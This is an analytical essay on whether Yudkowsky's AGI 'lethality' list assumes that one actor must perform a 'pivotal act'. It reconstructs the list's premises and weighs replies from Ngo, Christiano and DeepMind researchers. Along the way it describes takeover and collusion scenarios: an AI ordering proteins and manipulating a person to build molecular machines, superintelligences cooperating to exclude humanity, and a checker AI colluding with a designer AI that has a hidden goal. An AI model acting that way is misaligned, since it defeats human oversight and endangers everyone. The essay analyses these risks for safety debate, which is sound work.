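# Do arguments for AI doom assume that one actor must end the danger?

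## The lethality list and the idea of a pivotal act

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people can. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to do what its builders intend, or at least not to destroy them. Some researchers believe that a powerful enough unaligned AGI would kill everyone on Earth, and that somebody will build one on the present course. Perhaps the best-known statement of that view is the numbered list of forty-three "lethalities", or reasons to expect AGI to kill us, that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, had worked on the problem for about two decades by then. The list is often irritable, and he called it poorly organised.

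Most of the lethality list concerns machine learning. A few items near the beginning concern how many groups will be able to build AGI, how soon after one another, and what the first of them must do with its head start. Yudkowsky's answer to the last question is that the leader must carry out a "pivotal act", a large deliberate action after which nobody can build an AI that destroys the world. People usually imagine a powerful AI performing it. This sounds like a plan for one laboratory to seize control of everybody else's computers, and it raises the suspicion that the argument for doom assumed from the start that somebody has to win.

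### What the list claims

Yudkowsky's list has three sections. In Section A (items 1 to 9), he argues that the danger is real, that humanity cannot escape it by building only weak, harmless systems, and that failure on the first dangerous attempt is fatal. Section B (items 10 to 36) gives his technical arguments. He expects that training on weak systems will not carry over to strong ones, and he argues that training an AI on a goal does not put that goal inside it and that nobody can tell a model's intentions from its internal numbers. The section ends with a few schemes he considers unworkable, such as having several AIs police one another. In Section C (items 37 to 43), he argues that the field of AI safety picks problems on which it can appear to succeed, and that nobody has a plan.

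The argument needs both Section A and Section B. Someone could accept every item in Section B and conclude only that nobody should build a powerful AGI for a long while. In Section A, Yudkowsky argues that reaching this conclusion, however sensible, would save no one because somebody else would build one anyway.

Before item 1, he makes three remarks, numbered −3 to −1, that clarify what he is claiming. In the first, he takes two ideas for granted. Orthogonality is the thesis that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running.

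The second remark sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone at all survives. He does not ask for a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. Even before the list proper begins, though, his standard requires an AI that does something pivotal. An AI that harmed nobody because it could do very little would not meet it.

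In the third remark, Yudkowsky denies that any of this is impossible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of neural networks. For decades researchers built them with a smooth function called a sigmoid, which passes the training signal badly through many layers. The ReLU, a much simpler function that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, works far better, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. Alignment may have similarly simple solutions, but nobody has them, and Yudkowsky expects people to face the dangerous case without them.

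He claims that humanity is not on course to solve alignment in time and on the first critical try. He adds that a time limit with unlimited safe retries would be terrifying by historical standards, and so would a single try with unlimited time.

### Items 3 to 9

Items 1 and 2 give the background. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself, so Yudkowsky sees no reason for AGI to stop at the human level or to improve slowly enough for people to react. He also thinks a sufficiently capable system with even limited means of affecting the outside world could stop depending on human infrastructure. His usual example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a lab that makes proteins to order, then persuades an unwitting person to mix the proteins, which form the first stage of a microscopic factory.

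Item 3 concerns the first critical try, the first time an AI runs at a level where nobody could survive a failure of alignment. Yudkowsky lists several ways an AI might reach that level. It might be smart enough to build microscopic machinery and have permission to do it. It might lack permission but be able to get online anyway and pay a human to combine the ingredients. It might be able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or understand people well enough to manipulate them like machines through any two-way contact. Engineers can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker systems, whose failures do no lasting harm, but beyond the threshold a sufficiently bad mistake kills them before they can learn from it. He thinks that with unlimited retries people would find out within a century which ideas work, and that most of the real lethality comes from not having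 those retries.

In item 4, Yudkowsky argues that deciding not to build AGI would not be enough. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which AI models train and run, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. He writes that two years after the leading actor gains the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it. Over time, weaker and weaker actors, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power, will gain it too. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the point at which weaker actors can do this, unless progress in both hardware and software came to a complete halt across the whole Earth. In 2022 he did not think the powerful actors were holding back together, since people who openly scorned talk of AGI safety were running some of the large laboratories. His example was Facebook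 AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta, and he uses it as the usual example of a rival in the items that follow.

In item 5 Yudkowsky argues that building a weak system, safe because it is weak, is not enough, because more actors will later be able to build a stronger one, and one of them will. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later, when it catches up with the leader. He used to call this the trade-off between safe and useful.

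In item 6, Yudkowsky argues that the builders must align a system that can perform a "pivotal act". While only one actor or a few have AGI, they must use it for an act strong enough to prevent other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His example is "burn all GPUs".

Item 7 considers the hope of getting the same result from an AI that is passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm whatever it aims at. Yudkowsky says nobody has ever named such a "pivotal weak act" because none exists. He argues that if people could stop all other AGI projects by their own efforts, they could do it today without waiting for AI. Evidently they cannot, because their opponents do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. They must therefore rely on a system that works out things they were nowhere near working out themselves, and that system is no longer weak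 enough to be safe. He allows that putting GPT-4 on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments might be nice, but says it would not stop Facebook AI Research six months later, or, if somebody did stop that laboratory, an eager open-source group a year later.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, and Yudkowsky seems to know it. In a long online discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, he imagined aliens who promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He agreed that a shallow system that searched very widely and never learned to think about anything but proofs would then offer a plausible road to safety. Such an AI would do what mathematicians could not, and it might still be fairly safe. If item 7 is true, it is because no narrow, harmless output of that kind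 would stop the other builders in our world. One good counterexample would refute that claim about which acts are available.

In item 9 he concludes that the builders of a safe system would have to run it in a regime where it could kill everybody or make itself even more dangerous, and where only its successful design would stop it. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators maintain the properties that hold it in check. In item 8 he argues against one way of avoiding this danger, claiming that abilities generalise, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

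Each item rules out an alternative that the previous one left open. The items are less exact about timing. The rival arrives after six months in item 5, after "six months or three years" in item 6, and after a year in one place in item 7. In the discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave three months to two years, in the best case, as the time during which very few actors would have AGI. He derives none of these figures, and uses them to indicate that the interval is short compared with the time it takes to solve a hard scientific problem. The argument needs the interval to be short, but it seems to need no more precision than that.

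### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a site where he was assembling something like an alignment textbook. The current text of Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It describes this as a good event that upsets the gameboard, either by settling a win or by drastically raising the chance of one.

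The definition of a pivotal act did not originally include the word "positive". A pivotal event was anything that would make a large difference a billion years later, including an AI converting the galaxies into paperclips. In November 2021 a commenter on the discussion with Ngo pointed out that hardly anybody used "pivotal" that way. People asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, and the answer would be very different if ways of destroying the world counted, because destroying it looks much easier. With Yudkowsky's agreement, the commenter rewrote the entry to limit pivotal acts to good ones, call bad events of the same size existential catastrophes, and call the two together "astronomically significant events".

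The same commenter reported that in conversation the term usually meant something more specific, an act that ends the acute risk period, when some actor could build an AI that kills everyone and nothing reliably prevents it. Item 6 of the lethality list is close to this usage, since the act there has to prevent other people from building the fatal AGI. The billion-year definition is wider because it would also cover an event that greatly changed the odds without stopping any rival.

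Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people would be strongly tempted to stretch it and should resist. On Arbital, an AI that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance does not qualify, because it would add only one input among many and leave the basic situation unchanged. An enthusiast might still argue that it bears on the fate of the world because it would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research. Grant applicants would be making the same mistake if they linked unemployed truck drivers to slower growth, slower growth to hostility between nations, and hostility to an AI arms race. Curing cancer and earning a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal in this sense either.

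A deck of cards can illustrate how much an act must change to be pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red if good and black if bad, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some other card stops the deal. A card that raised the share of remaining aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that made the dealer deal one per cent more slowly would not be pivotal either.

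This wording doesn't require a single actor, or even an AI. The first example of a potential pivotal act is enhancing human intelligence enough that the best enhanced people are markedly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones, and many institutions might achieve that. The idea of a single actor first appears in item 6, which requires the act to happen while those who hold AGI are "few or one".

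People soon began to use the term more loosely than its definition allowed. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raymond Arnold, who writes on the same forums, asked them to return to the original meaning. He had begun to hear the term only in 2020, and it spread quickly after MIRI released its 2021 conversations. He thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition, and he saw them use it for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second plan that turns the extra time into a win. For example, if that plan works provided humanity survives six years after AGI arrives, a six-year delay is enough. Arnold answered that the people stretching the term were not offering a second plan, and that some of them seemed surprised when he told them they needed one.

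Another commenter wanted to drop the phrase "pivotal act" altogether, because it draws an artificial line between possible actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones. Arnold had some sympathy with this, but replied that people who reject the frame should leave it alone instead of watering it down. He also thought it captured something they should keep, which is that the world has to get out of the acute risk period somehow. Many vague plans sound helpful but, in his view, would not achieve this even if they were all combined.

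### Why burn all GPUs

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs as an example of a pivotal act, not as a proposal. In his discussion with Ngo, he described building self-replicating machines of molecular size that work in the open air, and using them only to melt GPUs. He chose this example because it is roughly as powerful as a pivotal act would need to be, and roughly as far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss. If somebody asks how he dares suggest such a thing, he can truthfully answer that he does not intend to do it.

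In item 6 he calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required, because the machines would have to find every GPU in a complicated open world without hurting people or wrecking anything vital, and aligning an AI to manage all that would be needlessly hard. If it were not an overestimate, he points out, burning all GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the right answer, and he could not disown it. He has an easier act in mind but does not name it, which leaves a gap in the argument. Everything in items 7 and 9 about the danger of the necessary AI depends on the smallest sufficient act being close to the example, and a reader has to take the word "mild" on trust.

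The example also works as a test of alignment proposals, even for readers who don't believe in molecular machines. The test is to ask how a proposal could be used to align a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals turn out to apply only to systems that couldn't do this. Others would allow a system that powerful but do nothing to make it easy to align.

Yudkowsky applied the scale to a pivotal act that Ngo proposed, an AI that would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought this more dangerous than molecular engineering, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He would prefer to try almost any other pivotal act first.

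### Neighbouring ideas

Several other terms are easily confused with "pivotal act". One is "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough power for one actor to impose its will on all others. This is a position rather than an action, and an actor could hold it without ever using it to end the acute risk period. Governments thinking about AGI tend to focus on this position. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, an analysis for the policy research organisation RAND, warn of a race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. A state could win that race and dominate its rivals for a generation, yet still face the risk that its own AI, or a stolen copy, would kill everyone.

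The GPU example involves both a pivotal act and a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that machines able to find and melt every GPU on Earth could melt other things with little extra effort, or make a threat to do so credible. Whoever performed that act would have a decisive strategic advantage, whether they wanted one or not, for as long as they controlled the machines. He also admitted that he did not see how any laboratory or government would come to perform a pivotal act knowingly. The most he could picture was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a sealed-off team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. A questioner replied that larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI, and the people who ran it, from such a small state.

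A world is unipolar if a single actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several actors hold comparable power, whether before or after a pivotal act. A pivotal act by one laboratory could in principle leave the world multipolar, for instance if it only prevented anyone from assembling large clusters of chips. In practice, somebody would have to control whatever prevented this.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who thinks that even intending to perform a pivotal act does harm, proposed two further terms. A pivotal outcome is a world made safe, and a pivotal process reaches that outcome through the separate acts of many institutions. His example is a much more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic devices that physically shut down equipment on which rogue AI appears to be running. One institution that imposed this on everybody would have carried out a pivotal act, while various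 states and companies could reach the same result through a pivotal process by designing and building the devices and installing them in their own jurisdictions.

### Hard cases

If somebody destroyed every GPU on Earth but left the chip factories standing, the factories would make more, and the situation would eventually be much the same as before. In 2021, a commenter raised the reverse case, nuclear strikes on every chip factory. Yudkowsky declined to call this pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to run AGI on the old hardware. He would count a set of machines that melted the GPU farms and then kept anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, stopping development indefinitely until someone chose to unlock it.

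The commenter fairly answered that if AI is going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would multiply the time for solving alignment by something between five and twenty. Under the definition, as the reply to Arnold about second plans makes clear, the delay is pivotal for someone who has good reason to think ten years will be enough, and otherwise it is a postponement. So to be pivotal, burning all GPUs must be combined with either a research plan that fits inside the delay or enforcement that lasts as long as necessary. Other commenters noted that enforcement would be difficult, since farms of ordinary processors can do much of the same work and chip designers would learn to disguise their products. A defender of the example replied that anyone able to melt the world's GPUs could also take further action. That is probably right, but it turns one act into an open-ended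 campaign of enforcement.

Fast emulations of human researchers are pivotal by Arbital's definition but not by the standard of item 6. In Arbital's example, an AI with molecular technology, which its builders have kept from modelling human minds in any detail, scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at ten thousand times normal speed. Each researcher gets about twenty-seven years in a single day, and about five thousand in six months. The entry counts this as pivotal, even though the researchers might still fail to save the world, because it changes what decides the outcome. Without it, the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. It falls short of item 6 because no rival has to stop. It would meet that standard only if the researchers finished within the interval and then used what they had found, or if, as one participant in the later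 debate suggested, they monitored AGI projects everywhere and stepped in locally before anything dangerous happened. The scanning also requires a formidable AI, so the case doesn't help anyone looking for a pivotal weak act.

A treaty reached without AI is the hardest case to fit into Yudkowsky's scheme. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline example, without giving a reason. The reason may be that regimes lapse, or that a treaty stops the deal without drawing a red ace. The entry's card metaphor includes a joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing, and the entry rates that card as astronomically significant and not necessarily good. Under item 6, a treaty that really stopped everyone for long enough would do exactly what a pivotal act has to do, and nobody would need a dangerous AI to bring it about. Yudkowsky's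 objection in 2022 was that no such treaty was available, because the necessary parties did not want it. That is a judgement about politics, and politics can change. MIRI's (2024) communications strategy made it the institute's objective to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide.

The last case is an AI that persuades governments to agree to such a shutdown. If the AI only supplies good arguments and evidence, it is one of many influences on the decision, and the guard on the term "pivotal act" excludes it for the same reason that it excludes the theorem-prover. If it is so persuasive that governments do what it wants regardless of the merits, its action may well be pivotal, but then it is the AI of item 3 that can manipulate people like machines, and it is not passively safe. A system could fall between these two, better than any human adviser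 at showing officials what is true but unable to make them believe what is false. Yudkowsky's dilemma gives no strong reason to think that such a system is impossible. He would presumably object that nobody can tell from the outside whether a system is staying within those limits. But that objection concerns trust in the AI, and it is separate from the claim in item 7 that a weak act would not work.

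### The question

It is therefore unclear whether the demand for a pivotal act is a premise of the argument for doom or a conclusion. If the argument rests on a theory of victory in which one actor wins, a reader who rejects that theory may also set aside the deadline and the rival six months behind. If the theory is a conclusion, Yudkowsky starts from claims about how dangerous one unaligned AGI would be, how quickly the ability to build one spreads and how poor the prospects for agreement are, and he infers that a single leader must perform a pivotal act because he has ruled out the alternatives. The order of items 3 to 9 favours the second reading, but only weakly, since someone already sure of the conclusion could have arranged the steps to lead there.

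One way to find out is to change the theory of victory and see which difficulties remain. There are three serious alternatives. Many actors with aligned AIs of comparable strength might contain a rogue system among them, so no one would have to stop all the others in advance. Safety might build up in small steps, through better oversight, earlier warnings and failures that people survive and learn from, with no single decisive moment. Or governments might halt the development of dangerous AI by international agreement, as MIRI now proposes. Each would remove the lone actor of item 6, but they may differ in whether they also remove the first critical try and the deadline, or leave them for defenders, overseers and treaty inspectors to face.

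## Which claims in the list need one actor to act first

People may accuse Yudkowsky of presupposing a single winner for at least three reasons. They may think a claim in the list is false without a unipolar endgame, that is, a plan in which one actor or a very few stop everyone else while still ahead. They may think the claim would still be true without that endgame but would lose its force. For example, probably no AI weak enough to be safe could melt every GPU on Earth, but that is a problem only for a plan that requires melting them. Or they may have the order backwards, because Yudkowsky infers the endgame from the claim. In that case, a reader who rejects the endgame still has to answer the claim.

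*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects ratings and comments on the list from eight members of that laboratory's alignment team. They often agreed with an item as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and many such answers were recorded as "mostly agree" or "unclear". The team concluded that it should have asked for separate scores for agreement and contribution to the risk. Some respondents also worked from short summaries instead of the original items, and the tables sort each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't tell whether the person who rejected item 6 also rejected item 7. The written comments are more useful because in several of them the respondent names the other item on which the answer depends.

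### The argument in seven premises

Yudkowsky did not write out his argument as premises and a conclusion. It can be reconstructed with seven premises:

1. Lethality premise: one uncontained, unaligned AI of dangerous capability is enough to kill everyone.
2. Spread premise: the number of actors able to build such an AI keeps growing.
3. Failure premise: among many builders, at least one will build it unaligned.
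4. No-containment premise: other actors, their AIs and their defences would not stop it once it runs.
5. No-agreement premise: the actors will not all refrain from building it for long enough.
6. Single-actor premise: prevention must come from one actor, or very few, while they are ahead.
7. Power premise: prevention takes an AI too capable to be passively safe.

Items 1 to 3 support the lethality premise, and item 4 supports both the spread premise and the no-agreement premise. Most of Section B supports the failure premise. Items 34 and 35, about AIs cooperating with one another, support the no-containment premise, as does the sudden strike Yudkowsky imagines in item 2. He introduces the single-actor premise in item 6 and defends the power premise in item 7.

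According to the lethality and no-containment premises, a single unaligned AI is enough, and nobody can rescue the situation afterwards. According to the spread and failure premises, somebody will sooner or later run such an AI if builders are free to do so. Suppose each builder independently has a one in ten chance of a fatal failure. With the six builders of item 4 (the leader and the five who follow within two years), the chance that at least one fails is about 47 per cent, and with twenty builders it is about 88 per cent. Real builders copy each other's methods, so their failures would not be independent, which would lower the true figures. But the later builders in item 4 are weaker actors and may well be less careful, which would raise them.

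The no-agreement premise adds that the builders will be free to build. It follows that everyone dies unless somebody stops would-be builders who do not intend to stop. This intermediate conclusion, the need for prevention, does not specify which actor stops them or whether that actor uses an AI to do so.

The last two premises fill those gaps and yield item 6, in which the few who have AGI must use a powerful one to stop the rest. The lethality premise then applies again, to the leader's own AI. If prevention takes an AI of dangerous capability, the leader must align that AI on the first critical try, before a rival arrives. Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from applying the lethality premise both to the original danger and to the AI meant to prevent it.

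The single-actor premise does not follow from the five before it. Under the no-agreement premise, not everybody will hold back voluntarily, but a large group of governments might still be able to force a few holdouts to stop. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, passed quickly over this gap in a comment on the list. He thought most readers would find it obvious that if many groups deploy AGI, at least one will destroy the world. He complained that they had mostly avoided "the obvious next thought", that one of the first AGI groups must find some fast way to prevent AGI from proliferating. Given the premises, somebody clearly must do this, but the claim that it must be one of the first AGI groups needs its own defence.

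### What each item uses

Five of the relevant items are in Section B. In item 11, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on millions of cheap, safe attempts at an easier task will not give it the ability to save the world. The builders would need both its abilities and its alignment to carry over to a task they could never rehearse. His example is burning all GPUs, which they could not try and fail to do a thousand times because people would notice.

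In item 26, Yudkowsky discusses interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He argues that if researchers discovered that a medium-strength system was planning to kill everyone, DeepMind might refuse to run it, but Facebook AI Research would destroy the world two years later. The discovery would not tell anybody how to build a strong system without such plans. In item 30, he argues that any pivotal plan people cannot already carry out will depend on things the AI has worked out and they have not, so they cannot fully check the plan before acting on it.

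Items 34 and 35 concern several AIs. Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He also argues that people couldn't keep AIs in check by having one inspect another's work. In his example, an AI whose hidden goal is to make staples designs molecular machinery, and an AI whose hidden goal is to make paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that let the design through.

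| Item | Yudkowsky's claim | Premises it uses | What is left without the single-actor premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alignment must work on the first critical try | Lethality, no containment | All of it |
| 4 | Holding back from AGI only delays the deadline | Lethality, spread, failure, no containment, no agreement | All of it |
| 5 | A weak, safe system is not enough | The same five as item 4 | All of it |
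| 6 | The few who have AGI must perform a pivotal act with it | All seven | The need for prevention |
| 7 | No passively safe AI could perform such an act | No agreement, power and, less visibly, single actor | The claim as applied to a lone laboratory |
| 9 | The builders of a safe system must run it where it could kill everybody | Lethality and power, with the task from item 6 | A prediction that somebody will run such systems |
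| 11 | Cheap, safe training cannot teach an AI to save the world | Power, with the task from item 6 | A general point about tasks too costly to rehearse |
| 26 | Detecting a murderous AI does not save anyone | The same five as item 4; power for the part about strong systems | The part about rivals |
| 30 | People cannot check a pivotal plan before using it | Power, with the task from item 6 | The claim as applied to one very large plan |
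| 34 | Superintelligences would cooperate without humanity | None; it supports no containment | All of it, with more force |
| 35 | AIs set against each other would collude | None; it supports no containment | All of it, with more force |

### Deleting the single-actor premise

To see how much depends on the single-actor premise, a reader can drop it, keep the other six and go through the items again.

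Item 3 doesn't need one actor to act first. Yudkowsky gives several routes to the critical level. Only one, an AI with permission to build microscopic machinery, resembles a pivotal act in progress, and any builder could run into the others. One DeepMind respondent observed that if "dangerous" just means that failure implies extinction, the item is a truism. On that reading, the question is whether anyone will run a system at that level, and items 4 and 5 give the reasons to expect that someone will. Item 3 depends much more on the premise that a rogue system can't be contained. If other people's defences could stop one, the first failure at a given level of capability would be a disaster that some people survived, and there would be a second try.

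In item 4, the leading actor only marks the start of a two-year period, after which five more actors can also destroy the world. The claim assumes nothing about what the leader should do. The DeepMind comments on this item are about agreement between actors and hardly address whether one of them must win. One respondent thought that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy time. Another thought that extreme things can happen in global politics when circumstances are extreme. Item 5 depends on item 4, and one respondent agreed with it "assuming #4". Another disagreed because narrow AI might help people to cooperate, which is also an objection to the no-agreement premise.

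Item 6 changes most without the single-actor premise. The DeepMind team listed it among the items its members disagreed with most. They accepted that somebody has to end the acute risk period, but not that a small number of actors must do it through a discrete, unilateral action. In terms of the seven premises, they accepted the need for prevention and rejected the single-actor premise.

The individual comments are more varied. One respondent thought that people could end the period without using an AGI at all, which rejects the power premise. Another mostly agreed with the item but objected that "act" sounds like a single fast move, when an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. The longest comment argued that a tiny group wants to build a very ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority of the world would support making many systems that are more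 limited instead. If so, the majority has to restrain a minority, and nobody needs to be ahead in AI to take part.

Item 7 is harder to classify. The claim that there are no pivotal weak acts does not seem to involve a winner, but Yudkowsky's reason for it is that "you" face opponents on roughly your own level. This is plausible if "you" are one laboratory among half a dozen, but much less so if "you" are most of the world's governments and the opponents are a few firms within their borders. Governments that have not acted may lack the will or the evidence, rather than intelligence that only a dangerous AI could supply. So item 7 relies partly on the single-actor premise to explain why the two sides are evenly matched. The respondents' agreement was similarly conditional. One agreed "with caveats about cooperation", and another agreed if the aim is to prevent any other AGI.

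Without the pivotal-act framing, item 9 becomes a prediction instead of a requirement. One respondent mostly disagreed with the item because of that framing, but still expected machine-learning systems to operate in dangerous regimes. This respondent thought people will probably run unsafe AGIs that do nothing pivotal, and rejected the implied advice that "we" should run a pivotal one. The danger to everyone else is much the same whether item 9 is a requirement or a prediction, but as a prediction it gives careful builders no reason to take the risk themselves.

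Items 11 and 30 lose more force if no single actor has to end the danger, because the difficulty they describe comes from the size of the task. A leader with six months to act may have no option but one large plan that nobody can rehearse or check. Governments, companies and researchers working separately would use AI for many smaller jobs, and they could practise some of these and inspect others. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky about these questions for years, makes both points in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects early systems to do impressive projects by learning smaller tasks with short feedback loops and then combining those abilities in large collaborations. He also thinks that in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it.

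A defender of item 30 replied in 2026 that even if people could in principle understand a design for GPU-melting machines, they might need months or years to confirm that the machines would attack only GPUs. This is a reasonable point about that design, but it depends on the deadline, which comes from the spread premise.

Item 26 contains two claims. The first, that a rival would go ahead if DeepMind refused to run the system, does not require a single winner. The second, that detecting murderous plans in a medium system does not help anyone build a safe strong one, is true but matters only to someone who has to build a strong one. Several DeepMind respondents mostly agreed with the item but thought it understated the value of detecting such plans. One wrote that if interpretability showed conclusively that an existing prototype was trying to kill people, it would dramatically change the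 conversation in machine learning, in the laboratories and in the wider world. That would weaken the case for the no-agreement premise.

Items 34 and 35 describe a world with many powerful AIs, so they cannot presuppose a unipolar one. They matter more without the single-actor premise, because such a world becomes one of the main alternatives. Whether or not they are sound, their scope is narrower than the premise they support, because the AIs in both are unaligned. Neither covers a world where most of the AIs are aligned and one is not, which is what people hoping for mutual defence have in mind. For that case, Yudkowsky relies on the speed and completeness of the attack he describes in item 2.

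Item 42, which is not in the table, also depends partly on the endgame. In it, Yudkowsky writes that surviving worlds have a written plan for how to survive, and that ours has none. A leader about to perform a pivotal act would need a plan, but a world that became safe through many separate decisions might not have one that anybody could read in advance. Both Christiano and the DeepMind team doubted that survival requires the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for.

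### Items on how alignment fails

Items 10 and 12 to 24 are Yudkowsky's arguments about training. If they are true, they apply to every laboratory, no matter how many there are. Critics of these items disagree with him about how gradually capabilities will grow and how training works, and they could have the same disagreement if there were only one AI project.

The pivotal act is also connected to these items because it gives careful builders a reason to run a dangerous AI. In item 10, for example, the problem of carrying alignment over from safe to dangerous conditions arises only if somebody runs an AI at a dangerous level. Yudkowsky argues that careful builders must do this, because they have to perform a pivotal act and a weaker system could not do it, and that somebody else will do it anyway. Without the single-actor premise, careful builders may be able to stay below the dangerous level,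 but the items on how alignment fails still apply to the others.

In November 2021, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah drafted a summary of Yudkowsky's argument. In Shah's version, people keep improving AI until they reach AGI, and then either the world ends or somebody performs a pivotal act before a careless actor ends it. In either case the AI must be producing "high-impact, world-rewriting plans", and such plans are what make it dangerous. If those are the only two possibilities, the pivotal act is part of the technical argument. A reader might object that there is a third possibility, in which many moderately capable systems do useful work and none of them rewrites the world.

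The objection is less damaging given Shah's next step, which is that developers select systems that can do impressive things and so will eventually get one capable of high-impact plans, whether or not anybody asked for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked him to change some of the wording and to call it the argument of one particular dialogue, not Yudkowsky's main argument. Ordinary commercial selection is enough to support the items on alignment failure without any theory of victory.

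### The case that the dependence runs deeper

Checking the list item by item could miss an assumption made before item 1. In his second preliminary remark, Yudkowsky defines success in terms of a "pivotally useful AGI". Accepting that standard means accepting that the job is to build a very powerful system and use it for a very large task.

Yudkowsky applies the same standard whenever he rejects a proposal. He rejects restricting an AI to safe uses in item 5, giving GPT-4 a Twitter account in item 7 and looking inside models in item 26. Each time, at least part of his reason is that Facebook AI Research would go on to destroy the world. Hardly any single piece of safety research could pass this test. A health service that required each measure to end an epidemic on its own would reject vaccination in one district after another, even though the measures might have worked together. Yudkowsky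 would reply that adding up weak measures does not stop a determined rival. Sometimes he would be right, but applying the test means assuming he is always right.

Bensinger commented that many alignment questions "crucially hinge on" which task people are trying to align the AGI to do, and that it was strange to treat the questions and the task as separate subjects. If so, the difficulty that Yudkowsky describes in Section B is partly the difficulty of aligning something like the GPU-burner, and a reader who rejects item 6 should also expect alignment to be easier. One alignment researcher made the related objection that melting GPUs fits a particular approach to alignment, in which people build a corrigible AI (one that accepts correction and shutdown) for a limited task. The researcher was more hopeful about teaching an AI human values outright, and preferred the term "AI defence system"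 because it leaves the system's form open.

### The case that the pivotal act is a conclusion

The preamble also contains a looser standard, that anyone at all should survive by whatever strategy, which does not require one actor to win. Yudkowsky treats this standard and the pivotally useful AGI as the same, but they are the same only if items 4 to 7 are correct. He therefore uses a conclusion before arguing for it, which is poor exposition but not a circular argument, because items 4 and 5 do not rely on the preamble.

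He also allowed that the conclusion might be wrong. In his 2021 discussions he said only that no act within human power seemed to exist "so far as I can tell". Someone who simply assumed that one actor must win would have had no reason to look for such an act first. In item 4 he also gives reasons for not relying on joint restraint, though they may be mistaken.

MIRI's later actions are better evidence than the wording of the list. When the institute began campaigning for a worldwide shutdown, it still believed that the danger was extreme and that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. If MIRI had inferred the danger from the need for one actor to end it, it could not easily have given up the idea that one actor was needed and still believed in the danger.

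Other people have never accepted the pivotal act but still hold some of the danger claims. Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. He also agrees that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, requiring a kind of coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. Yet he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the easy gains that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively, and no single one of these has to be decisive.

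The evidence favours the view that the need for a pivotal act is a conclusion, not a premise, of the argument that AI is dangerous. But Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom also requires every other way out to be very unlikely. Christiano thinks that restricting powerful computers through ordinary political influence would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that it still seems much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall probability of survival. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky's low estimate of survival comes from a judgement about politics, and most of the list's technical claims could be true without justifying it.

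### Competitiveness instead of pivotal acts

Christiano advised restating the problem. In an online exchange, he wrote that he wants AI to do a wide variety of tasks, such as running factories, writing software, managing militaries and helping laboratories to negotiate and enforce agreements. It should do them about as well as an unaligned AI would, so that people who use aligned AI can hold their own against a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely. The technical problem is therefore to build competitive AI that does not disempower humanity. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly because Yudkowsky is very sceptical about this. Christiano wrote that even on that pessimistic view, Yudkowsky should probably "just be complaining about competitiveness problems" and leave out the speculation about what a pivotal act would need.

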